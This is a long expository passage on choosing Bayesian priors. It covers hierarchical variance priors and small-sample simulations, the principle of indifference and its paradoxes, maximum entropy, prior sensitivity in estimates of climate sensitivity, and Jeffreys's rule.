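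Gelman's *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (2006) showed the same thing with real data on coaching for the Scholastic Aptitude Test in eight schools. Test scores ranged from 200 to 800, and Gelman considered about 100 points a realistic upper limit for τ. With a uniform prior on τ, most of the posterior lay below 20 points, with a modest tail above. An inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior concentrated on values between about 0.5 and 5, and the posterior closely matched it. With an inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior, the posterior peaked even more sharply near zero. Both inverse-gamma priors made the schools look more alike than the uniform prior did.

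The uniform prior on τ failed when Gelman kept only the first three schools. The posterior then had a very long tail, extending well above τ = 100. With three groups, the likelihood falls like 1/τ² at large τ, so doubling a large threshold only halves the probability that τ exceeds it, and the posterior mean of τ is infinite. With two groups, the posterior is improper. A uniform prior on the variance τ² puts even more weight on large values and needs at least four groups to give a proper posterior.

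For the three schools, Gelman used a half-Cauchy prior, with density proportional to 1/(τ² + 25²) for positive τ. This prior puts half its probability below 25 points and 16 per cent above 100. It removed most of the implausible tail, and at small values of τ the posterior still closely followed the likelihood. Gelman recommended starting with the uniform prior on τ when there are five or more groups, and using a half-Cauchy or a related half-t prior when there are fewer or when the analyst wants more prior information. Even with more groups, the uniform prior tends to produce estimates of τ that are somewhat too high.

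Later work mostly supports moving away from the inverse-gamma default. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) criticizes the inverse-gamma prior because its density, unlike the half-Cauchy density, drops to zero at τ = 0. It finds the resulting distortion especially bad when most true effects are close to zero. In the simulations of *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of τ, but inverse-gamma priors generally had similar coverage with shorter intervals. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) keeps the inverse-gamma family but chooses its parameters so that the prior peaks at a plausible variance. It advises against extremely uninformative variance priors in small samples.

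Kass and Natarajan (2006), in *A Default Conjugate Prior for Variance Components in Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, note that William Browne and David Draper found the uniform prior to work well for a single group variance. By 2018, Gelman's blog had shifted to a different prior. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018) favours a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. This is a much stronger assumption than a uniform prior, and it makes sense only if the analyst has first scaled the data so that 1 is a large difference.

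### Proper priors that hide an improper posterior

The inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior is proper for every positive ε, so it always gives a proper posterior, which an improper prior may not. But Berger thinks that if an improper prior leads to an improper posterior, replacing it with a vague proper prior "can only hide—not solve—the problem". As ε approaches zero, the inverse-gamma prior approaches a flat prior on log τ, which gives an improper posterior because infinite weight accumulates near τ = 0. A small positive ε makes the total weight finite, but most of the posterior probability can still lie near zero, and how near depends on ε.

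The trial of twelve shows how large the effect can be. If none of the patients recover, a constant prior on the log-odds gives an improper posterior. An analyst might avoid this by using a wide normal prior on the log-odds, centred on zero. The posterior median for the recovery rate is then about 1 in 6,000 if the prior's standard deviation is 10, and about 1 in 10³⁰ if it is 100. A uniform prior on the rate itself gives about 5 per cent. Both normal priors are proper and seem cautious, but zero recoveries put only an upper limit on the rate, and the prior's width determines how far below that limit the estimate falls.

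Such priors also imply implausible rates among patients. A normal prior on the log-odds with a standard deviation of 5 puts 56 per cent of its probability on rates below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent. When Lüdecke and colleagues simulated data from a similarly wide prior in their study of hospital falls, the predicted probabilities of a fall clustered near 0 and 1, with few in the plausible range between.

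Berger adds that an analyst who used the improper prior would typically notice the problem, because the computation would not converge. That seems too optimistic, since Tak and colleagues' program did not reveal the failure in their case, and Berger says elsewhere in the same article that simulation can make improper posteriors hard to identify. The point about vague proper priors still holds, because they produce no such failure to detect.

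Cutting off a flat prior at a large bound K has the same weakness. If the posterior without the bound is improper, the results at K and 2K can differ greatly. For example, with two schools and a uniform prior on τ from 0 to K, each doubling of K adds about the same area to the tail. Berger accepts bounds only if the analyst carefully checks how the results change when the bounds change.

Berger calls these habits "pseudo-Bayes". The term also covers priors centred on the data, which use the data twice, and priors adjusted until the answer looks nice. Berger concedes that such methods can be extremely effective in practice, but objects that they have neither careful expert judgement nor the mathematical study of a formal rule to guarantee good performance, so analysts must validate them in some other way. For a group variance, Berger recommends a density for τ² proportional to 1/τ, which is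 the same as a uniform prior on τ. Gelman recommends the same default when there are enough groups.

### Simulations with eight patients

Simulations can measure this distortion because the researcher knows the true values. In *Analyzing small data sets using Bayesian estimation*, van de Schoot, Broere and colleagues (2015) used data from 78 burn survivors, some of whom had needed mechanical ventilation, who reported post-traumatic stress symptoms three times in a year. The model had seven parameters, including the effect of ventilation on the trend in symptoms and three variances that describe how patients differ. They treated the estimates from the real data as the true values and generated 1,000 data sets of eight patients each. They analysed these by maximum likelihood, which uses no prior, and by Bayesian methods with the default priors of the program Mplus. After seeing the results,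 they tried other priors for the variances.

| Result with eight patients | Maximum likelihood | Mplus defaults | Inverse-gamma(0.5, 0.5) for variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in variance of average level | −9% | +69% | 0% |
| Bias in variance of linear trend | −23% | +84% | −4% |
| Bias in variance of curvature | −15% | +55% | −10% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals for ventilation effect | 86% | 99% | 94% |
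| Data sets with a significant ventilation effect | 28% | 5% | 17% |

The Mplus default prior erred in the opposite direction from the inverse-gamma prior in Gelman's example. It gives all positive values of a variance the same density, so it does not restrict the upper tail. In one data set, the simulation draws for a variance whose true value was 199 included spikes above 60,000. An inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior reduced the spikes but did not remove them.

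The estimated ventilation effect was biased by less than 1 per cent under both maximum likelihood and the default priors. But inflated variances made the intervals under the default priors so wide that they failed to detect a real effect in 95 per cent of the data sets. Maximum likelihood detected the effect more often, partly because its intervals were too narrow.

The good result for inverse-gamma(0.5, 0.5) is somewhat suspect because van de Schoot and colleagues picked it as the best of four priors by comparing estimates with true values, which an ordinary researcher would not have. The result also depends on the units. This prior has the weight of one extra observation with a squared deviation of 1, which hardly matters when variances are in the hundreds. If the researchers had scored symptoms from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, the variance of 199 would have become 0.02, and the extra observation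 would have outweighed the data from all eight patients.

Different software can also give different answers from the same data because the default priors differ. Smid and Winter compare Mplus with blavaan, a package for the programming language R. For the average level of a measured variable, Mplus uses a normal prior with a standard deviation of 100,000, and blavaan uses one with a standard deviation of 32. For variances, blavaan replaces the constant density with a gamma distribution on a different scale. Smid and Winter also cite a comparison in which several default priors behaved very differently in small samples and none was consistently best. Researchers who accept the defaults are therefore choosing a prior when they choose a program, often without knowing it.

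Smid and Winter blame much of the trouble on the width of the priors. On a mathematics test scored from 0 to 100, the Mplus prior for the average puts only 0.04 per cent of its probability on possible scores. This does little harm, because even a few test results produce a likelihood that rules out an average of 50,000. But data from a few groups do not rule out a huge variance in the same way.

### Where wide priors do well

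Wide priors usually suit regression slopes, as they do averages. In *The Importance of Prior Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Statistics*, Depaoli, Winter and Visser (2020) simulated a regression with two predictors whose true slopes were 1 and 0.5. They tested eleven sets of priors at three sample sizes, using 500 data sets for each combination. With 25 observations, the very wide Mplus default gave average errors of 0.03 per cent for the first slope and 4 per cent for the second. Narrow priors centred on the wrong values did much worse. For the first slope, a prior centred on 0.25 gave an average error of −40 per cent, and one centred on 3 gave +158 per cent. These errors fell to −14 and +40 per cent with 100 observations, and to −1 and +4 per cent with 1,000.

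The largest of these errors came from an extreme assumption, since a prior centred on 3 with a variance of 0.05 puts the true slope about nine standard deviations from its centre. The default's low bias also does not make it the best choice. With 25 observations, its mean squared error for the first slope was 0.047, compared with 0.012 for a narrow prior that happened to be centred on the true slope. A prior with a variance of 0.1 centred on half the true slope had a mean squared error of 0.050. In this simulation, the centre of a fairly informative prior could be wrong by a factor of two and the prior would still do about as well as the default.

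The regression simulation by Lüdecke and colleagues gave similar results. They set the true slope at 0.3 and varied the sample from 20 to 200 observations, using five prior centres from −0.6 to 0.6 and four prior widths. They simulated 100 data sets for each of the 380 combinations. Priors with standard deviations of 1 or 0.58 kept the estimate close to 0.3 wherever they were centred, while the two narrower ones pulled it towards their own centres in small samples. The weighted-average formula for normal data explains the size of the pull. With 20 observations and a prior centred on −0.6, the formula gives an estimate of about 0.26 for a standard deviation of 1 and about −0.2 for the narrowest, 0.19. The simulation shows that a standard deviation of 1 is wide enough for a slope expected to lie between −1 and 1, but it did not test flat priors or any with a larger standard deviation.

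Default priors can also work well for proportions. In a simulation Berger reports, intervals based on Jeffreys priors had close to their stated coverage with samples of 20.

Dropping the prior does not make small-sample estimates reliable. Maximum likelihood underestimated every variance in the burn-survivor simulation and produced the very wide interval in the Hamburg falls data. The standard prior of the R package rstanarm, which is centred on no effect and fairly wide, lowered the odds ratio in the falls data from 8.87 to 6.90 and the upper limit of its interval from 165 to 53. A flat prior would have given a result close to maximum likelihood, and Lüdecke and colleagues advise against using one when events are this sparse.

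Liu (2025), in *A Hybrid APIM-CFGM Model for Longitudinal Non-Exchangeable Dyads*, compared the two approaches on still smaller data. Liu simulated 50 pairs of students, each made up of an experienced mentor and a newcomer, who reported their sense of belonging five times, and fitted a model with 20 coefficients. The Bayesian version used the software's default priors, which were flat for the slopes and mildly informative for the variation between pairs. With 50 or 30 pairs, the two methods' estimates agreed to the second decimal place.

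With five pairs, maximum likelihood and the Bayesian analysis with default priors gave similar estimates but different uncertainties. For the mentors' rate of change, the maximum likelihood standard error was 0.96, while the posterior standard deviation was 1.47. Maximum likelihood also estimated one variance as exactly zero. The effect of a partner's momentary feeling of rapport was near zero with 50 pairs but −0.76 with five, with a standard error of 0.49. The default priors did not correct this misleading estimate, though the credible interval comfortably included zero. Liu drew only one random set of five pairs, so the comparison cannot show whether the wider intervals have the right coverage, but they are at least more believable for a model with four times as many coefficients as pairs.

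Kass and Wasserman warn against trusting default priors when data are few relative to the number of parameters, and their warning fits most of these cases. Efron's example has one observation per parameter, and the burn-survivor simulation has about one patient per parameter. The regression with 25 observations had only four parameters, and the default prior did well there. Van de Schoot and colleagues suggest that maximum likelihood or default priors are reasonable once the sample is at least three times the number of parameters. Kass and Wasserman also see a use for default priors when an analyst does not know whether the sample counts as large.

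A ratio based on all the observations can still be misleading in a hierarchical model. The relevant sample size for estimating τ, the spread between schools, is the number of schools. Testing thousands more pupils in Gelman's three schools would measure each school's effect almost perfectly, but under a uniform prior on τ, the posterior for τ would still have such a long tail that its mean would be infinite.

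## Equal probabilities as an expression of ignorance

Analysts choose flat priors partly for convenience and partly because equal probabilities seem an honest way to express ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a quantity has no grounds for favouring one value over another. John Maynard Keynes named this idea the principle of indifference. His statement of it, quoted in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015), amounts to saying that if a person knows of no reason to assert one of several alternatives rather than another, then relative to that knowledge each alternative has the same probability. With k alternatives, exactly one of which is true, each has probability 1/k. These probabilities describe the person's knowledge and don't imply that the alternatives would occur equally often.

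### Where the principle works

The principle is most convincing when the alternatives differ only in their labels. Suppose someone picks up a die that may be loaded, with no idea which face the loading favours. Swapping the labels on any two faces would leave everything the person knows unchanged, so it should leave the probabilities unchanged too. Kass and Wasserman note that only the uniform distribution stays the same under every such swap. Each face therefore gets a probability of 1/6 on the next roll. With ordinary dice, the equal probabilities rest on more than ignorance. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously, so the physical set-up fixes the probabilities.

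The principle has also led to successful predictions. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon worked out how often a needle dropped on a floor would touch one of a set of parallel lines drawn two needle lengths apart. Treating the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line as uniform and independent gives 1/π, or about 32 per cent. According to Bas van Fraassen's chapter *Indifference*, several experiments have since agreed excellently with this prediction. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, adds that James Clerk Maxwell predicted the viscosity of gases by treating certain arrangements of molecules as equally possible. The predicted effect of density seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it.

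Laplace's rule of succession extends the principle to learning from data. Give every recovery rate θ from 0 to 1 the same prior density and observe s recoveries among n patients. The probability that the next patient recovers is the average of θ over the posterior, which is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1):

p(next recovers | s of n) = ∫ θ p(θ | s of n) dθ = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

Before any data, the rule gives 1/2, and after three recoveries in twelve it gives the 4/14 found earlier. Kass and Wasserman report an argument for this prior that the historian Stephen Stigler found in Bayes's essay. On this reading, Bayes was indifferent about the number of successes in n trials, which can be observed. If every number from 0 to n is equally probable for every n, the prior on θ must be uniform.

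### The same ignorance, different probabilities

The main objection is that the principle contradicts itself. It has four premises:

1. If a person knows of no reason to favour any of several alternatives, they have equal probabilities.
2. An ignorant person can often divide the same subject into alternatives in several ways, and has no reason to favour any alternative in any of the divisions.
3. Two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability.
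4. Equal probabilities in one division can give an event a different probability from equal probabilities in another.

Assigning equal probabilities under different divisions of the same possibilities can give one event two different probabilities. This conflict follows from arithmetic, and probability theory requires equivalent descriptions of an event to have the same probability. A defender of the principle of indifference therefore has to restrict it or deny that ignorance is symmetrical in every division.

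Kass and Wasserman retell Glenn Shafer's example about whether there is life near the star Sirius. Someone with no information might list two possibilities, life or no life, and give each a probability of 1/2. The same person might instead list three (life, planets without life, and no planets), and life would then get 1/3, even though the person has learned nothing new.

Van Fraassen's example is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If every length from 0 to 2 cm is equally probable, the probability that a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm is 1/2. But such a cube has a face area of at most 1 cm², out of a possible 4 cm², so a uniform distribution for area gives 1/4. Its volume is at most 1 cm³, out of a possible 8 cm³, so a uniform distribution for volume gives 1/8. Squaring or cubing a length stretches the upper part of the range more than the lower part, so at most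 one of the three quantities can have a uniform distribution.

Joseph Bertrand posed the best-known problem of this kind in 1889. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle of radius R is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. A chord is longer exactly when its midpoint lies within R/2 of the centre. If the midpoint's distance from the centre is uniformly distributed between 0 and R, the probability is 1/2. If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the probability is 1/4, because a circle of radius R/2 has a quarter of the area. If one end of the chord is fixed and the other is equally likely to be anywhere on the circumference, the probability is 1/3. The first two answers differ for the same reason as the answers for the length and area of a cube.

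The same problem arises with the twelve patients. Suppose an analyst puts a uniform prior on θ², the probability that two patients both recover. This is equivalent to a Beta(2, 1) prior on θ. Compared with a uniform prior on θ, it halves the prior probability that θ is below one half, from 50 to 25 per cent, and raises the posterior mean from 28.6 to 33.3 per cent.

Assigning equal probabilities to sequences of outcomes has a more drastic effect. Twelve patients can produce 4,096 different sequences of recoveries and failures. Giving each sequence the same probability is equivalent to being certain that θ is 50 per cent, so the thirteenth patient's chance of recovery stays at 1/2 even if the first twelve all fail to recover. Laplace's rule instead requires equal probabilities for the 13 possible totals of recoveries. The single sequence with no recoveries then has probability 1/13, while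 each of the 220 sequences with three recoveries has probability 1/2,860. Both assignments treat a list of alternatives equally, but only Laplace's lets the results of the trial change the estimated chance of recovery for the next patient.

### Looking for the right alternatives

Kass and Wasserman do not think the Sirius problem is serious in practice, because scientists use their judgement to choose alternatives that are meaningful for the question. They also mention the view that the decision being made can determine which distinctions are relevant. A buyer who pays for cubes by volume, for example, might treat volume as uniformly distributed. This is often sensible, but a second buyer with the same information who pays by surface area would then give a different probability to the same event. Van Fraassen objects that the principle was supposed to make up for missing information. If someone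 has to specify which quantity is uniform, that specification determines the probabilities and the principle is redundant.

Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the chord problem as a proof that relabelling events does not always preserve uniform probabilities. On this interpretation, the problem no longer looks like a contradiction, but anyone who needs a probability for the chord still has to choose a labelling.

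Jaynes tried to derive the right distribution from the statement of Bertrand's problem. He agreed that applying indifference to events is dangerous, because intuition is an unreliable guide to which events are alike, and proposed applying it to problems instead. If two people face problems that they cannot tell apart, they should assign the same probabilities. Bertrand did not specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so if the problem has a single answer, changing any of these should not affect it.

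Let r be the distance from the centre to the chord's midpoint. Indifference to orientation means that the probability density of the midpoint depends only on r. Indifference to size then restricts the density per unit of area to the form

f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q),

where q can be any positive number. Adding up this density within R/2 of the centre gives (1/2)^q for the probability of a long chord. No value of q gives the distribution in which the ends of the chords are uniform on the circumference, because ends that were uniform on one circle would not be uniform on a smaller circle inside it. To fix q, Jaynes considered a long straw that falls across two overlapping circles and produces a chord in each. The two sets of chords have matching distributions only if q is 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and Charles Tyler then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a 5-inch circle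 on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely.

Drory shows that the same three symmetries can also yield the other two answers. Suppose the experimenter throws a dart with a straw mounted on it, then turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If the circle moves slightly, the dart stays in place and the chord changes, whereas in Jaynes's set-up the line stays in place and the midpoint changes. Indifference to position then requires q to be 2, and the probability is 1/4. If the experimenter instead spins a needle once to choose a point on the circumference and again to choose a direction, only angles matter. Changing the circle's size or position does not affect these angles, and indifference to the direction in which the experimenter faces gives 1/3.

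Drory seems right that Jaynes's experiment could not independently confirm his analysis, because the analysis already described tossing straws. Jaynes had a good argument that a thrower would need extraordinary skill to produce different distributions on neighbouring circles. But that argument relies on knowledge about throwing, which the original question did not mention.

The symmetry method works better for the cubes. If the unit of measurement is irrelevant, intervals with the same ratio between their ends should have the same probability, which makes the density proportional to 1/x. Van Fraassen calculates that an edge between 1 and 3 cm then has a probability of log 2/log 3, or 63.1 per cent, of being at most 2 cm. The calculation for face areas between 1 and 9 cm² gives the same number. The method works only if the range excludes zero, because the density has infinite weight near zero.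 It therefore gives no answer for the original factory, whose cubes can be as small as you like.

The method also fails on another puzzle, from Richard von Mises. A glass holds 10 cc of water and wine, with at least 1 cc of each, and the task is to find the probability that at least half is water. Applying the 1/x density to the proportion of water gives 26.7 per cent, but applying it to the ratio of wine to water gives 50 per cent. Jaynes conceded that the method has no clear application here, because the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the resulting symmetries. Another way to handle the choice of scale is Jeffreys's rule, which derives a prior from the statistical model.

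### Evidence and accuracy

The philosopher Roger White defends the principle by arguing that the mistake lies in the claims of symmetry. In the cube example, suppose a person has equal reason to believe that the edge is below or above 1 cm, and equal reason to believe that the area lies in any of the four ranges 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 cm². An edge below 1 cm is the same event as an area below 1 cm², so the person has as much reason to believe that the area is between 1 and 2 cm² as that it is between 1 and 4 cm². This is absurd, because the wider range includes the narrower one and more. The argument reaches this absurdity without assigning any probabilities, so White concludes that the symmetry claims are false and the principle is not at fault.

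The argument assumes that if A has as much support as B, and B as much as C, then A has as much as C. This can fail if some evidence does not allow comparison at all, because having no more reason to believe A than B may then mean only that nobody can rank them. *Indifference to anti-humean chances* separates the weaker principle of Keynes and White, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives with symmetrical evidence, from the stronger claim that all alternatives are symmetrical when there is no evidence. The weaker principle avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't tell an ignorant person whether to treat length or area as uniform. *Impermissive Bayesianism* concludes that White's defence fails.

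Pettigrew, in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, defends the stronger claim with an argument about accuracy. A standard measure of the inaccuracy of a set of probabilities adds up the squared differences from the truth, where a true alternative counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If p₁, …, p_k are the probabilities and alternative i is true, the inaccuracy is

1 − 2pᵢ + (p₁² + … + p_k²).

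With three alternatives, equal probabilities give an inaccuracy of 2/3 whichever is true. Any other assignment gives at least one alternative a probability below 1/3 and makes the sum of the squared probabilities exceed 1/3, so the inaccuracy is above 2/3 if that alternative is true. For example, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 have an inaccuracy of 3/8 if the first alternative is true and 7/8 if it is false. Equal probabilities are therefore the best choice for someone who wants to minimize the worst-case inaccuracy.

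*Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) examines this reliance on a worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin. Someone willing to risk 7/8 for the chance of 3/8 is less cautious, but not obviously irrational. The calculation also takes the list of alternatives as given, so it recommends 1/2 for life near Sirius when there are two alternatives and 1/3 when there are three. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that Pettigrew's version of the principle makes learning from experience impossible, as happens with equal probabilities for every sequence of patients. Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, replies that such priors must be rationally permitted, however unwelcome their consequences, but no longer holds that they are rationally required. As Schwarz explains in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*,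 different rational priors on this later view reflect different attitudes to the risk of error. That makes the position easier to defend but gives up the claim that ignorance determines a single prior. Eva (2019), in *Principles of Indifference*, describes attempts to save the principle by refusing to pick one prior.

### Maximum entropy

People are rarely completely ignorant. Jaynes developed maximum entropy as a way to extend the principle to partial information. The entropy of a set of probabilities,

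H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k),

measures how uncertain they leave the outcome. The method is to choose the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. If there are no known facts, the result is the uniform distribution. If the known fact is that a quantity X has a certain average, the result has the form pᵢ ∝ exp(λXᵢ), with λ chosen to give that average. For a die whose average roll is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer, and the probabilities rise from 5 per cent for a one to 35 per cent for a six. Kass and Wasserman report many successes for the method, including in image processing.

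The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld criticised maximum entropy because it can conflict with Bayes' theorem. Suppose an analyst knows only that a die's expected roll is 3.5. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. A witness then reports that the roll was odd. Conditioning on this fact, as Bayes' theorem requires, gives 1/3 each to one, three and five. But if the analyst treats "odd" as a second known fact and maximises entropy again, keeping the expected roll at 3.5, the probabilities are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47.

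Defenders answer that the two calculations use different information. The expected roll was 3.5 before the witness spoke. Once the roll is known to be odd, conditioning lowers the expected value to 3, and keeping it at 3.5 assumes a further fact that nobody has learned. Suppose an analyst instead starts from the six equal probabilities and makes the smallest change, measured by relative entropy, that makes an odd roll certain. Each odd face then gets probability 1/3, in agreement with Bayes' theorem. This resolves the contradiction in the die example, but it means that an analyst has to know whether an average still holds after new data arrive, which the entropy formula cannot determine.

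The distinction generally cannot be avoided by treating "the expected roll is 3.5" as an event in a larger set of possibilities and conditioning on it. Kass and Wasserman cite a result by Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony showing that conditioning in such a set agrees with maximum entropy only if the analyst was already certain of the event.

Maximum entropy also depends on how one lists the alternatives. In Seidenfeld's example, one records the number on top of a die and whether the spots on its visible sides add up to less than, the same as, or more than that number. There are 14 possible combinations, because a one on top allows only "more", while a six allows all three. With no other information, maximum entropy gives each combination a probability of 1/14, so a six is three times as probable as a one. For continuous quantities, the method needs a starting density that represents ignorance,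 and Kass and Wasserman consider choosing it almost as hard as choosing a prior. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, find that maximum entropy handles the chord problem no better than indifference does and creates a new paradox.

### Climate sensitivity

The choice of a uniform scale has had consequences in climate science. Climate sensitivity, S, is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The doubling traps roughly an extra 4 watts per square metre. As the planet warms, it sheds more heat to space, and the feedback parameter λ is the extra heat shed for each degree. Warming stops when the two balance, so

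S = 4/λ.

A prior that is uniform in λ has a density proportional to 1/S² in terms of the sensitivity S, so it favours low values of S much more than a prior that is uniform in S. If S is known only to lie between 1 and 10 °C, the prior uniform in S gives a 61 per cent probability that S exceeds 4.5 °C, and the prior uniform in λ gives 14 per cent.

Weak data do not remove the difference. Suppose an analysis estimates λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.5, giving a best estimate of 3 °C for S. If both priors allow values of S up to 10 °C, the posterior probability that S exceeds 4.5 °C is 46 per cent with the prior uniform in S and 16 per cent with the prior uniform in λ. Raising the limit to 20 °C increases these to 57 and 18 per cent. Very high sensitivities all correspond to values of λ near zero, which are barely distinguishable with these data, so the likelihood hardly falls as S increases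 further. As with the spread between a few schools, the upper tail therefore depends largely on the prior and its cut-off.

Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, concluded that any probabilistic estimate of sensitivity depends critically on the investigator's prior assumptions. They proposed choosing the prior according to the purpose of the forecast, and for forecasts of warming this century they obtained a range for S of 1.4 to 4.1 °C, with a median of 2.4 °C. When the purpose is to estimate sensitivity itself, their proposal leads to a prior uniform in S, according to Lewis (2014), who criticises that choice in *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*. Choosing the prior by purpose resembles letting a buyer's needs determine whether length or volume is uniform, and two users with the same evidence but different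 purposes could assign different probabilities to the same sensitivity.

James Annan's blog post *comment on frame et al* (2006) praised the demonstration that plausible descriptions of ignorance can produce markedly different results, and called the choices behind them fairly arbitrary. Annan and Julia Hargreaves later argued against the uniform prior on S in a paper published online in 2009 and in print in 2011. Such a prior is hardly neutral, because a range of 0 to 20 °C gives a 70 per cent prior probability that S exceeds 6 °C. With priors they considered more reasonable, they found that the long upper tail "simply disappears", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *a tail of climate sensitivity*. Their 95 per cent upper limit was close to 4 °C and certainly well below 6 °C.

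By 2020 the evidence was much stronger. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, combined the physics of feedbacks with the historical record and evidence from past climates. Their baseline prior, uniform in λ, gave a 66 per cent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. The range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C when they varied their assumptions, including the prior. The strongest evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5 °C, where the two uniform priors differ so much, came from past climates. Work of this kind strongly influenced the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which raised the lower end of its likely range from 1.5 to 2.5 °C in its sixth assessment.

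## Priors derived from the statistical model

In 1946 Jeffreys proposed a rule that derives the prior from the statistical model, so the analyst does not have to decide whether a rate, its square or its odds should have the uniform prior. The model determines how easily data can distinguish neighbouring values of an unknown quantity, and the rule assigns higher prior density where those values are easier to distinguish.

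### Fisher information

The Fisher information, which set the width of the posterior in the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, comes from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the data, as a function of θ. If this curve bends sharply at its peak, even values close to the peak fit the data noticeably worse. The Fisher information is the average bend,

I(θ) = −E[∂² log p(x | θ)/∂θ²],

where E stands for the average over all the data that the model could produce if θ were the true value.

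For a single patient, let x be 1 for a recovery and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood is x log θ + (1 − x) log(1 − θ), and its second derivative is −x/θ² − (1 − x)/(1 − θ)². The average of x is θ, so

I(θ) = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)).

The Fisher information from one patient, I(θ), is 4 at a recovery rate of 50 per cent and about 101 at 1 per cent. With n independent patients the information is n times as large, and the standard error of the estimated rate is roughly 1/√(n I(θ)). For twelve patients, the standard error is 14 percentage points if the true rate is 50 per cent and 3 points if it is 1 per cent.

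### Jeffreys's rule

Jeffreys made the prior density proportional to √I(θ). For a proportion this is

θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2),

which is Beta(1/2, 1/2), the Jeffreys prior for the twelve patients. Its steep rise at both ends now has an explanation. The square root of the information counts how many standard errors fit into a small interval, so the rule gives equal probability to steps that the data can distinguish equally well. Going from 1 to 5 per cent is about three times as large a step, in standard errors, as going from 50 to 54 per cent. The prior accordingly gives 8 per cent probability to the lower range and 2.5 per cent to the upper one.

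An analyst who works with the odds φ = θ/(1 − θ) gets an equivalent prior. In terms of φ, the log-likelihood for one patient is x log φ − log(1 + φ), and the same steps as before give

I(φ) = 1/(φ(1 + φ)²), so the prior is proportional to φ^(−1/2)/(1 + φ).

To convert the prior for θ into a density for φ, we substitute θ = φ/(1 + φ) and multiply by dθ/dφ, which is 1/(1 + φ)². The result is again φ^(−1/2)/(1 + φ). A recovery rate below 10 per cent is the same event as odds below 1/9, and both versions of the prior give it a probability of 20.5 per cent. They agree under any smooth one-to-one change of scale, because the change multiplies √I and a density by the same factor.

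The rule also gives an answer for van Fraassen's factory, which makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, once somebody specifies how to measure a cube. If an inspector uses a ruler whose error is the same for all sizes, the Fisher information is constant in length, so the prior is uniform in length and an edge of at most 1 cm has probability 1/2. An inspector who weighs the cubes on a balance with a constant error gets a uniform prior for volume and a probability of 1/8. The answer no longer depends on whether the analyst works with length or volume, but it does depend on the instrument, which is odd because the instrument doesn't affect the size of the cubes.

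### A mean and a variance together

With several unknown parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix with one row and one column for each parameter. Jeffreys's general rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the matrix's determinant. This square root measures volume in the way that √I measures length for a single parameter. For normal measurements with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the matrix has 1/σ² and 2/σ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its determinant is 2/σ⁴, so the prior is proportional to 1/σ².

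Applying the rule to one parameter at a time gives a different prior. With σ fixed, it gives a constant prior for μ, and with μ fixed, it gives 1/σ for σ, so the product is 1/σ. Jeffreys noticed the conflict and rejected his general rule for this case.

His reason, as Kass and Wasserman explain it, concerns problems with several means. Suppose N measurements fall into k groups, each with its own mean but all with the same σ. The general rule gives the prior 1/σ^(k+1). The posterior for any one mean is then a t distribution, a bell curve whose tails are heavier when it has fewer "degrees of freedom", a measure of the information about σ. Estimating k means from the data uses up k degrees of freedom, so one would expect N − k, but the general rule gives N, whatever k is. With 30 measurements and the same observed average and pooled variance, someone estimating ten means would be no less certain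 about the first than someone estimating only one.

*Variance prior forms for high-dimensional Bayesian variable selection* (2018) interprets the extra powers of σ as pseudo-observations. In effect, the general rule adds one imaginary measurement for each mean, exactly equal to that mean, which makes σ look smaller than it is. Jeffreys's remedy was to judge the means and σ independently, which leads back to a prior of 1/σ for any number of means. This is sensible, but the general rule was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

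### Shifts and changes of unit

Symmetry arguments also lead to these priors. Suppose one scientist records a temperature in degrees Celsius and another adds 273 to work in kelvins. Both are estimating the unknown mean of a normal measurement, so both should use the same form of prior. Only a constant density keeps its form under every such shift. For an unknown spread σ, requiring the prior to keep its form in any unit of measurement gives 1/σ, just as it gave 1/x for the cubes.

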